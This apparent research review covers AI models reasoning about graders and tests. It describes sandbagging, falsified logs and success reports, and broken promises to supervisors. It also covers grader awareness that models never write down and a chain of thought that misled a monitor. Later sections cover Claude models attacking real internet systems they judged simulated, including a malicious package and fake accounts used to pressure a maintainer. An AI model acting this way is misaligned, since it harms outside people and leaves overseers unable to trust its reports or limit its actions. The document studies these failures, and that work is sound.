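- In Sandbagging QA (No Goal), the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will have a consequence it may not want, such as losing some of its abilities. Sandbagging means doing badly on purpose.
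- In Impossible Coding Task, the model has to fix a software problem that can't be fixed, and may falsely report success.
- In Log Falsification, the model has a goal it is under strong pressure to pursue, and has to record readings that exceed a required threshold.
- In Prisoner's Dilemma, the model plays repeated rounds and may deceive the other player to raise its score.

Thinking more about judges did not reliably improve o3's behaviour. In the survey test, o3 considered a growing range of ideas about what might earn a reward as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

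The sandbagging test is the best clue to what prompts this kind of reasoning. Both versions of the test told the model that it was being evaluated. In the first, a score above a threshold would block the model's release, and in the second, a score below the same threshold would. Over training, o3 thought more about the evaluation only in the first version, which gave it a reason to do badly. Knowing about the test was therefore not enough to cause the increase, which also depended on the stakes.

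Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in the log test the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

### From the last checkpoint to the released model

OpenAI then trained o3 further, including on alignment, before releasing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the rate of metagaming before and after this training for three of the tests.

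| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the coding test, the extra training made little difference. In the sandbagging test, metagaming more than doubled and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The log test looks like a success, since metagaming fell and misbehaviour dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%.

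But two different changes could have produced that fall. The released model may have become honest, so it records the true readings without needing to think about who might check them. Or it may still work out that a judge wants honest readings, but have learned not to write that down. In either case the model would behave well and rarely mention a judge, so we can't tell from the two low figures which change occurred. The two explanations predict different behaviour only where the model believes that nobody is checking, or that the judge prefers a falsified log. Schoen and Nitishinskaya left the question open and were working on ways to answer it.

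Metagaming was much rarer in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 1 in 10,000 sampled conversations between its own staff and its coding agent, Codex, and in about 3 in 10,000 sampled ChatGPT replies. The two figures come from different models, so they aren't comparable. None of the confirmed cases showed the model recognising that it was in real use.

### Noticing a judge and getting it wrong

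Outside evaluators noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in a test but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In the five tests above, o3 used the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 used the word for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment, so it may not simply reflect a mistake about who was running the test. As training went on, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" also came to refer more often to something outside the story. A search for "test" would have missed many of these passages, and finding them took a lot of reading by hand.

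A model makes a more serious mistake when it misreads what the judge rewards. In one transcript from the sandbagging test, the checkpoint reasoned that the testers must be looking for a model clever enough to do badly on purpose, and it gave wrong answers to show that it was clever. Follow-up experiments did not establish that this reasoning caused the wrong answers. In chains of thought like this, a model often considers several incompatible theories before it acts, and a reader can easily pick out the one that makes the best story.

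Newer models make such mistakes too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in June 2026, was completely wrong about the purpose of one of Apollo's sandbagging tests in about 70% of samples. OpenAI summarised Apollo's results in Sol's system card, the report it publishes with a new model.

A model with outdated beliefs can take a true detail as evidence of a test, which can force testers to make the test less accurate. Hobbhahn described an attempt to tell a model in OpenAI's o4-mini series about its successor. The model did not believe that anything called o4 or o5 existed, because it was sure that the next model had to be GPT-5. Apollo had to rewrite the test around that belief before the model found it plausible.

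### Alice and Bob

The definition of metagaming depends on where a task's story ends, and it isn't obvious who decides that. Suppose Alice and Bob each send a model the same message, asking for a function that sorts customer records. Alice just wants the function, and she would find it odd if the model wondered how she was going to check it. Bob will run tests on the function. He assumes that any sensible programmer would expect this, and he wants the model to think about what the tests will cover.

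Thinking about the tests is metagaming if Alice wrote the message, but part of the model's job if Bob did. Their messages are identical, so the model can't tell from the text which of them wrote it. People who play a tabletop game have read the rulebook and agree about what belongs to the game, whereas the model has only the message to go on.

The story is about customer records, and neither Alice nor Bob is in it. A model that tries to work out what the writer probably wants is therefore already reasoning about something outside the story, even if it correctly concludes that Bob wanted it to think about grading. If it doesn't try, it may guess wrong. So on a strict reading of the definition, a model can avoid metagaming only by luck.

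One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's examples of this difficulty comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions about what models know of their own circumstances. The model sees a passage and has to say whether it is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The passage is itself a test question, and the expected answer is yes. The late o3 checkpoint reasoned at length about what the phrase meant and where the passage might have come from, tried to remember the dataset, and answered incorrectly.

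It is hard to say what o3 should have done instead. Many people other than a model's developers run test questions on it, so the right answer depends on what the authors meant by "developers" and "oversee". The question is also explicitly about oversight, so a model can hardly answer without thinking about it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can reasonably reply that they used this example to show how tangled the reasoning can become, and that other cases are much clearer. When o3 has to fix software and wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer, it is plainly considering a judge that the task did not mention. It goes further when it has to answer a safety board and writes that it must "maximize final reward". Their definition also excludes cases where the story itself supplies all the available information about feedback and oversight, so thinking about Bob's tests would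 not count if he had listed them in his message. But he left them out because he thought they were obvious, so this exclusion doesn't apply to the message he sent.

They also describe metagaming as harmless in itself and useful for many purposes. They looked for signs that o3 had taken on a villainous character, as some models do after training on bad behaviour, and found none. The problem with the definition would affect a model only if somebody ordered it not to metagame, so it doesn't affect a researcher who is counting how often metagaming happens.

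The distinction would matter more if a developer penalised metagaming in training. A model would then have to guess whether each task came from an Alice or a Bob, and it would have an incentive not to reason openly about the answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn against such training because the model might only get better at avoiding detection.

One proposed remedy is for people to label their tasks. Bob could write "I will run tests on this, so think about what they might cover", and Alice could write that she wants nothing beyond the request. Labels would suit training exercises and ordinary work, where the author has no reason to hide anything. They can't work for covert tests, because an honest label would give the test away and false ones would make every label less trustworthy to models.

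The objection therefore defeats part of the definition but few of the measurements. Whether a thought lies "outside the story" depends on what the author intended, which a model can't tell from the text. But researchers can count how often a model brings up a judge, a reward or a monitor that its prompt doesn't mention. They can do this without knowing what the author intended, though the count can't show whether the thought was out of place.

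OpenAI's later work moves in this direction. The GPT-5.6 system card defines metagaming as reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model, instead of only about the situation in the prompt, and it leaves out the story. It also adds a score from 0 to 100 for how badly the metagaming undermined the test. Thoughts about the code's tests do little damage if a coding exercise is really there to check whether the model can write in capital letters, but they might spoil the result if the exercise is meant to measure programming. An AI model assigns the score by reading the chain of thought, so the score is an informed opinion about what influenced the behaviour. To find out whether a belief about the judge affects the behaviour, somebody has to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes too.

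### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Apollo used resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a transcript, in an early experiment. o3 behaved deceptively more often when researchers removed its remarks about being in a test and let it continue, and less often when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts. Both effects were partial. Hobbhahn suggested that the models may have had mixed aims, or that removing the visible remarks may have left some of the awareness in place.

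Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs, rather than habit, guide what it does. A student who writes long essays because past teachers liked them has a habit, while one who finds out what each new examiner likes and writes accordingly is seeking marks. The two may hand in identical essays until they meet an examiner who prefers short ones.

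A capable model may recognise a prompt as a trap if it describes the new grader's tastes, though that is the obvious way to introduce the grader. When one prompt set the grader's wishes against the users', GPT-5.5 took this for a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. Another model sided with the users explicitly because it thought graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If the first used double quotation marks more than the second did, the model was following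 the grader's preference over the users'.

The researchers needed the authorities' wishes to conflict because a model may treat one authority's wishes as evidence of another's. In an earlier attempt, they took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

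To compare behaviours with different starting rates, Højmark and colleagues used a gap in log-odds:

Δ = ln[*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)]

Here *R*₁ is how often the behaviour occurs in the copy that believes the grader likes it, and *R*₂ is how often it occurs in the other copy. A positive gap means the model shifts towards what it believes the grader likes. The logarithms keep a behaviour with a rate close to 0% or 100% from looking insensitive just because its rate has little room to change.

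They checked the method on models trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified the authority in each case. They then applied it to checkpoints from the same part of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. On average across 14 programming tests, o3 sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities.

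The most striking result came from a scenario in which the model could finish its task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Log-odds gap |
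|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, so its honesty in the other condition may well have depended on a belief that honesty would be rewarded.

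There are two reasons to be cautious about the early figures. Both sets of documents lowered that checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its usual level, perhaps because they mentioned honesty and promises so often. And none of these checkpoints had been through safety training, so the results don't show that the released o3 would do the same. But a second experiment found a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues took gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, and tested a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

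This method also avoids most of the trouble with Alice and Bob. It measures only whether the model acts differently when its belief about the grader changes, so it doesn't matter whether whoever wrote the task wanted the model to think about grading. It even works on a model that never mentions a grader.

### Do models behave differently when a task looks graded?

It is puzzling that models are so useful if they follow the grader's wishes whenever they can. Many people use the latest models every day for advice on designing software, where no answer key exists, and the models don't look for one. A rival account is that a model learns one way of behaving for graded episodes and another for everything else. A graded episode is a self-contained task with a clear measure of success and usually no person replying along the way. Similarly, most people try to guess what the examiner wants in an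 exam but don't look for a mark scheme when a colleague asks their opinion.

The account has an advantage over one based on evaluation awareness, because graded exercises may stay recognisable, while testers can make a covert test look just like real use.

The rates of metagaming fit the account fairly well. OpenAI found a lot of metagaming when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol impossible coding tasks, but a "vanishingly low" amount when it replayed real conversations for Sol to continue. It also found metagaming in Sol's training exercises, where the rate rose slightly overall and varied widely between sets of exercises. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on context and limit their claims to the programming environments they tested, which is exactly where the rival account predicts it. Their results and the same models' good everyday behaviour could therefore each be typical of the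 setting in which they were observed.

But real conversations differ from impossible coding tasks in more than appearance. They are often easier, they tend to be shorter, and a person is usually there to object. People who report frequent cheating in real use often leave agents to work alone for hours on very hard problems. Difficulty or lack of supervision might therefore explain the difference in cheating, even if the task's appearance has no effect.

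The two versions of the sandbagging test count against the simplest form of the account, in which looking like a graded test is enough to trigger reasoning about the evaluation. The versions looked equally like graded tests, since both openly described an evaluation with a score and a threshold, but o3's reasoning about the evaluation increased in only one of them. If looking like a graded test does trigger this reasoning, it does so only in combination with something else, such as a conflict between doing well and the model's goals.

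A better test would apply Højmark and colleagues' method to the rival account. Researchers could write one programming task in two versions, one with a running score and automatic messages, and the other as a request from a colleague who says what the program is for. Both versions would have the same difficulty, length and amount of supervision. Researchers would then give both versions to copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs about the grader. If the rival account is right, the copies should behave very differently in the version with the score and nearly alike in the version with the colleague's request. If the model seeks the grader's approval everywhere, the difference between the copies should be about the same in both versions.

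Even if the account is correct, it is only partly reassuring. When a company leaves an agent running overnight with orders to continue until every check passes, the real work resembles a graded episode. The agent might then behave as it does in tests, even though people depend on the results.

### Fewer remarks, or quieter ones?

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how hard it has become to tell whether models are thinking about their judges more or less. Apollo found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. On OpenAI's own tests, however, Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5 did. Both results can be true because Apollo and OpenAI used different tests, and Apollo counted only remarks about alignment tests, while OpenAI counted any reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring.

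The UK government's AI Security Institute got lower rates again when it had Sol work as a research assistant on AI safety. According to OpenAI's summary, Sol showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of these runs, and in 9% of runs that began partway through a transcript in which an AI had already started to sabotage the research. The same model's evaluation-awareness rate can thus be 3%, 9% or 16%, depending on who tests it and how.

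Apollo warned that its lower figure could mean either that Sol is less aware of tests or that its awareness is harder to see. METR (2026), another organisation that evaluates AI models, also saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in Sol. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. It objects to tests that examine only what a model does and writes before its release, and wants deeper access to developers' internal systems so that it can tell whether a model has fewer undesirable tendencies or is hiding them.

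There is some evidence that models reason about their judges without saying so. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, the model therefore took such an action without mentioning the grader. They also report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the task nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unstated reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

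Remarks about simulation are similarly easy to miss. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) had AI agents run the life support of a simulated Moon base. Nothing in their instructions or instruments used the word "simulation". Habdank counted the runs in which an agent used that word, or a closely related one, in its recorded reasoning during the first six shifts, when the base was running normally.

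| Model | Runs with recorded reasoning | Runs that mentioned simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 1 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69 | 14 (20%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74 | 25 (34%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 140 | 11 (8%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 72 | 54 (75%) |

The words never appeared in the reports the agents wrote at the end of these shifts. Anyone who read only the reports would have thought every agent believed the base was real.

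The count is rough because an agent may use the word "simulated" while thinking about how the equipment works, and an agent that suspects a simulation may not write it down. Grok 4.7 also reasoned at greater length than Grok 4.6, although it still mentioned simulation about ten times as often for the same amount of text. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) often saw models remark that they were in a test when the setting was an invented company where AI agents divided up work on behalf of their employees, so such remarks are not limited to moon bases or to tests that look like emergencies.

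Habdank's results also show that an agent's remarks about simulation may reveal little about what it will do next. In two later conditions of the experiment, Grok 4.7 mentioned simulation in five runs out of six. It protected the crew in every run of one condition and endangered them in every run of the other.

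## Can AI models tell a simulation from the real world?

The agents that called Habdank's Moon base a simulation were right. In other tests in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models decided that systems on the real internet were simulated or belonged to an exercise, and attacked them for hours. Lack of evidence does not fully explain the mistake, because two of the models could usually recognise signs of the real internet when researchers showed them one at a time, but explained away many of the same signs while working on a task. Telling a model what it was allowed to touch generally changed its behaviour more than giving it further evidence that its targets were real.

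### Four incidents on the open internet

The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Each prompt described a fictional target and said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't list the systems that the model could attack, and the models ran without the safeguards that block this kind of work in Anthropic's released products.

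Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven runs, each of which took between about 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What it took its targets to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Time ran out |
| An internal research model | Part of a simulated internet, until it recognised a real company | It stopped its attack |
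| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | It used up its token budget |

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Such incidents are therefore rare, although most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

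### From honest mistake to biased reasoning

Anthropic's view of the incidents changed over the summer. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three then involved, had stopped once it realised its target was real.

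By September, Anthropic thought it had drawn overly strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

These accounts predict different responses to stronger evidence. If a model has made an honest mistake, the evidence should correct it and change what the model does. If the model reasons towards whatever lets it finish the task, it may only produce new justifications for continuing. Anthropic could test this by editing the transcripts and resampling.

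### Mythos 5 and the evidence in front of it

Mythos 5 reached the internet early in its run and decided to publish a malicious package in a public software registry, expecting its fictional target to install it. It wrote that doing this on the real registry would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the registry was simulated. When 15 outside systems installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

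One of Mythos 5's reasons was that the systems it reached gave the year, correctly, as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged them. Like the o4-mini model that refused to accept that its successor existed, Mythos 5 treated a true detail as a sign of a test because its knowledge was out of date.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run without the rest of the transcript and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted the evidence as coming from a real system only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and taken no position on the other 27%.

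The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer the question every time, whereas Mythos 5 raised it only when it chose to. Mythos 5 had also read that there was no internet access, which gave it a good reason to start out sceptical, and the copies hadn't. A good enough replica would produce the same outputs as the real internet, so each realistic output would do little to change a sceptic's mind.

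But scepticism should have weakened as the run went on. Mythos 5 could reach a wide range of working websites, so either somebody had built convincing copies of them all for one exercise, or the statement in the prompt was wrong. Configuration errors are common, and a single one would have explained everything Mythos 5 saw. It never systematically tested which was true.

Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero for a long stretch in the second half of the run.

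The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. This means that something besides the evidence was affecting the answers, though it doesn't establish which ones were sincere.

In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2% without any new evidence. It also argued that its next step was harmless in itself. A 5% chance was enough reason to stop under the rule for acting under doubt, since an attack on strangers is surely more than 19 times as bad as failing an exercise. When Anthropic challenged the model on why it was going ahead, it withdrew its admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its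 actions in only 7%.

#### Changing the evidence

Anthropic then added details that made the internet look more real and resampled Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one continuation, it wrote that it seemed to be looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

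Anthropic then added a line to an output stating that the machine on the other end was a live host on the public internet, not a replica. After reading this, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

This last result counts against the theory that Mythos 5 knew the truth all along and didn't care. If that were so, the added line would have given it no new information and should have made no difference. The pattern fits a model that avoids attacking what it accepts is real but treats almost any remaining doubt as permission to continue.

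#### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated during 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the tool's text indicated that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a particular word. Activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

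This is weak evidence of a hidden belief. The autoencoder's descriptions are sometimes fabricated, and the second tool gives scores only for single words. The autoencoder also described a few of Mythos 5's answers as building a justification for continuing, but those answers did contain arguments for continuing, so the descriptions may only summarise the text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and gives more weight to the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions.

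Whatever Mythos 5 believed, its written reasoning misled another AI model, a monitor that Anthropic used to check the transcript for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, actions and results. Reading a model's reasoning usually helps to catch bad behaviour, but here the monitor accepted the argument that everything was simulated.

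### The model that investigated

The research model took the question much more seriously. Its practice target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while searching for it. The model ran tests and reasoned at great length about whether this internet was real, then concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

The evidence was mixed. Security certificates matched the genuine ones, but a well-known public collection of files was missing, and some replies arrived faster than the model thought possible over a real connection. A separate copy of the model judged each piece of evidence on its own and classified 66% as pointing to the real internet. During the run, the research model had classified 31% that way, 38% as pointing to a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest.

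This gap is smaller than the one for Mythos 5, partly because Anthropic examined only the period when the research model was debating the question. The model made the same mistake in 75% of Anthropic's replays of that period, concluding that it was in a simulation. It had gathered useful evidence, but its tests didn't prevent the mistake because it weighed the results unevenly.

Anthropic told the model that it had accepted signs of a simulation at face value and explained away signs of reality. The model at least partly agreed every time, and in 28% of its answers it revised its judgement of the environment. The question was leading, so some of this agreement may have been politeness. Still, agreement was not automatic, since Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of its answers about its own run.

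Late in the run, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. This decision had encouraged Anthropic in July, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the same point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays.

That figure is hard to extend to a long run. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions. If a model that ignores the company's name once is likely to keep ignoring it, many runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

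The company's name did matter, because the model never stopped when Anthropic replaced it with a fictional one. When Anthropic wrote into the model's chain of thought that the company was real, the model stopped in every replay. In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the earlier period of debate and gave the model only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. The model then left those targets alone in every replay, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. A model that keeps searching like this may eventually mistake something real for a legitimate target, even if it judges most of its targets correctly.

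### Knowing that a target is real, and knowing whether it is allowed

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website even though it had recognised that the site was real. Its assigned target was fictional but had nearly the same name as the company. After failing to find the flag in the expected place, the model came across the company's website, noted that it had real users, and then copied and changed some of their records.

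Anthropic stopped the transcript at various points during the attack and questioned the model. In 89% of answers it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it was authorised to access the company's system. It usually supposed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach the site. On average, it still put the probability that the company had nothing to do with the exercise at 25%.

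In replays of key moments, the model raised the question of ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time. But it was capable of recognising that it had no permission, and did so every time Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system.

Anthropic resampled the moment when the model discovered the company, adding a different clue each time.

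| What Anthropic added | Any action against the company's system | Scanning, changing data or trying to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The company's record made no clear difference, as expected, since the model already thought the company was real. The notice and the operator's message addressed what the model was wrong about.

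The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar error. It never described its environment as simulated, but it treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. It considered that they might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise in only 1%.

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra usually concluded, correctly, that its surroundings were fake, but some of the systems it attacked were outside the scope of its task. A security exercise can permit attacks on some real machines and forbid attacks on some simulated ones.

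Models seem to confuse whether a target is real with whether they have permission to attack it. Opus 4.7 inferred that it had permission because it could reach a real company. In the institute's experiments, Mythos 5 sometimes argued that its target must be simulated because no responsible organiser would send it to attack a stranger. That argument assumes that the organisers had sent it to attack that target, which was what it needed to establish.

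### The UK institute's replay study

The experiments followed a separate incident in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given models internet access for a security exercise and turned off some of their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

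Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real. Mythos 5 had referred to the maintainer as a "persona", which suggested that it might have mistaken a real person for a character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation.

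The researchers used compaction, in which software replaces the history of a long run with a summary so that the model can continue. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and removed wording that falsely described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that the maintainer was out of scope. After reading the summary, the model either continued the task, with another AI model imitating the internet, or answered questions about the maintainer.

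With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as continuing it, and not every run ended in a completed attack. When they also told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it continued in three of 25 runs.

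Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, a single unambiguous line had been enough to make Mythos 5 drop its plan. The most likely explanation for the difference is where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while the clarifications here were scattered through a long summary that still listed the next steps of the attack. Mythos 5 then had up to 50 turns in which it could return to the plan. In both sets of experiments, evidence about reality changed the model's statements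 more easily than its behaviour, and an explicit prohibition had a large effect.

#### Was the reasoning motivated?

Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was only weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated. In about 1% of answers, Mythos 5 argued that independent sources agreeing about the date was a sign of a good simulation, although such agreement is, if anything, evidence against a simulation.

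Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model they compared, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that let it continue. The researchers regard this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", with finishing the task as the probable motive.

A model that was nearly certain from the start that it was in an exercise would also make errors that all pointed the same way, whether or not it wanted to continue. But a fixed assumption doesn't explain why the model became more convinced over time. In runs with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime. It judged that the evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise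 in 18 of 25 runs, and towards a link in only one.

A third possibility is that the model tends to stay consistent with what it has recently written and done. This would produce the same drift without anything like a motive. The experiments don't separate the two explanations well, and both may be partly right.

### What stopped the models

Anthropic's experiment with scope reminders supports the idea that recent activity strongly influences a model's behaviour. Shortly before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it read, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, and 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The other models Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

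A reminder at the start of a run may therefore lose its effect long before the model needs it. Repeating it might help, though Anthropic tested only single reminders. In July, Anthropic also suggested that a prompt clearly stating the scope from the start would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether.

Permission to give up had an even larger effect on the research model. Anthropic changed the model's instructions to say that, if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible, it could end the task with a particular command without penalty. In replays from the point where the model found that its target had shut down, it gave up within four turns every time. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

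The early version of Opus 4.6 shows what can happen when a model can't end a task. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

#### Training for the same problem

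Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training. Many of the training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In some tasks that involved operating a computer, the intended solution was unavailable, and Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that nothing was real. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. Such excuses appeared in about 0.025% of its training episodes and became less common as training went on, so training did not obviously reward them. Anthropic found no single cause of the bias.

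Anthropic did find that it helped to use alignment exercises that make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting that it can't be done. It had early versions of these exercises when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out of the released version's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake.

In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued its training with a wider set of alignment exercises. An AI grader scored the severity of biased reasoning from 1 to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios, each run five times. The average was about 5.2 for the midway copy, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained with the wider set of exercises. This is better evidence than a comparison between different products, because the last two versions started from the same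 midway copy, but it still relies on simulated scenarios and an AI grader.

### Are newer models better, or more suspicious?

Newer Claude models did better when Anthropic had them continue the old transcripts. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Claude Opus 5 always declined to take the next step and Claude Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5 itself. But Opus 5 almost always went ahead from a similar point in the research model's transcript. These tests covered only one turn and started the new models in the middle of another model's work, so they can't show how often the new models would get into the same position by themselves.

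Anthropic and the UK institute therefore also built fully simulated environments, in which an AI model stands in for the internet. In Anthropic's version of the security exercise, the only solution was out of scope. The company counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. In a separate test with ordinary programming tasks, it checked whether models would try to leave their sandbox, the closed environment they are supposed to work in. The institute ran 100 security scenarios and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

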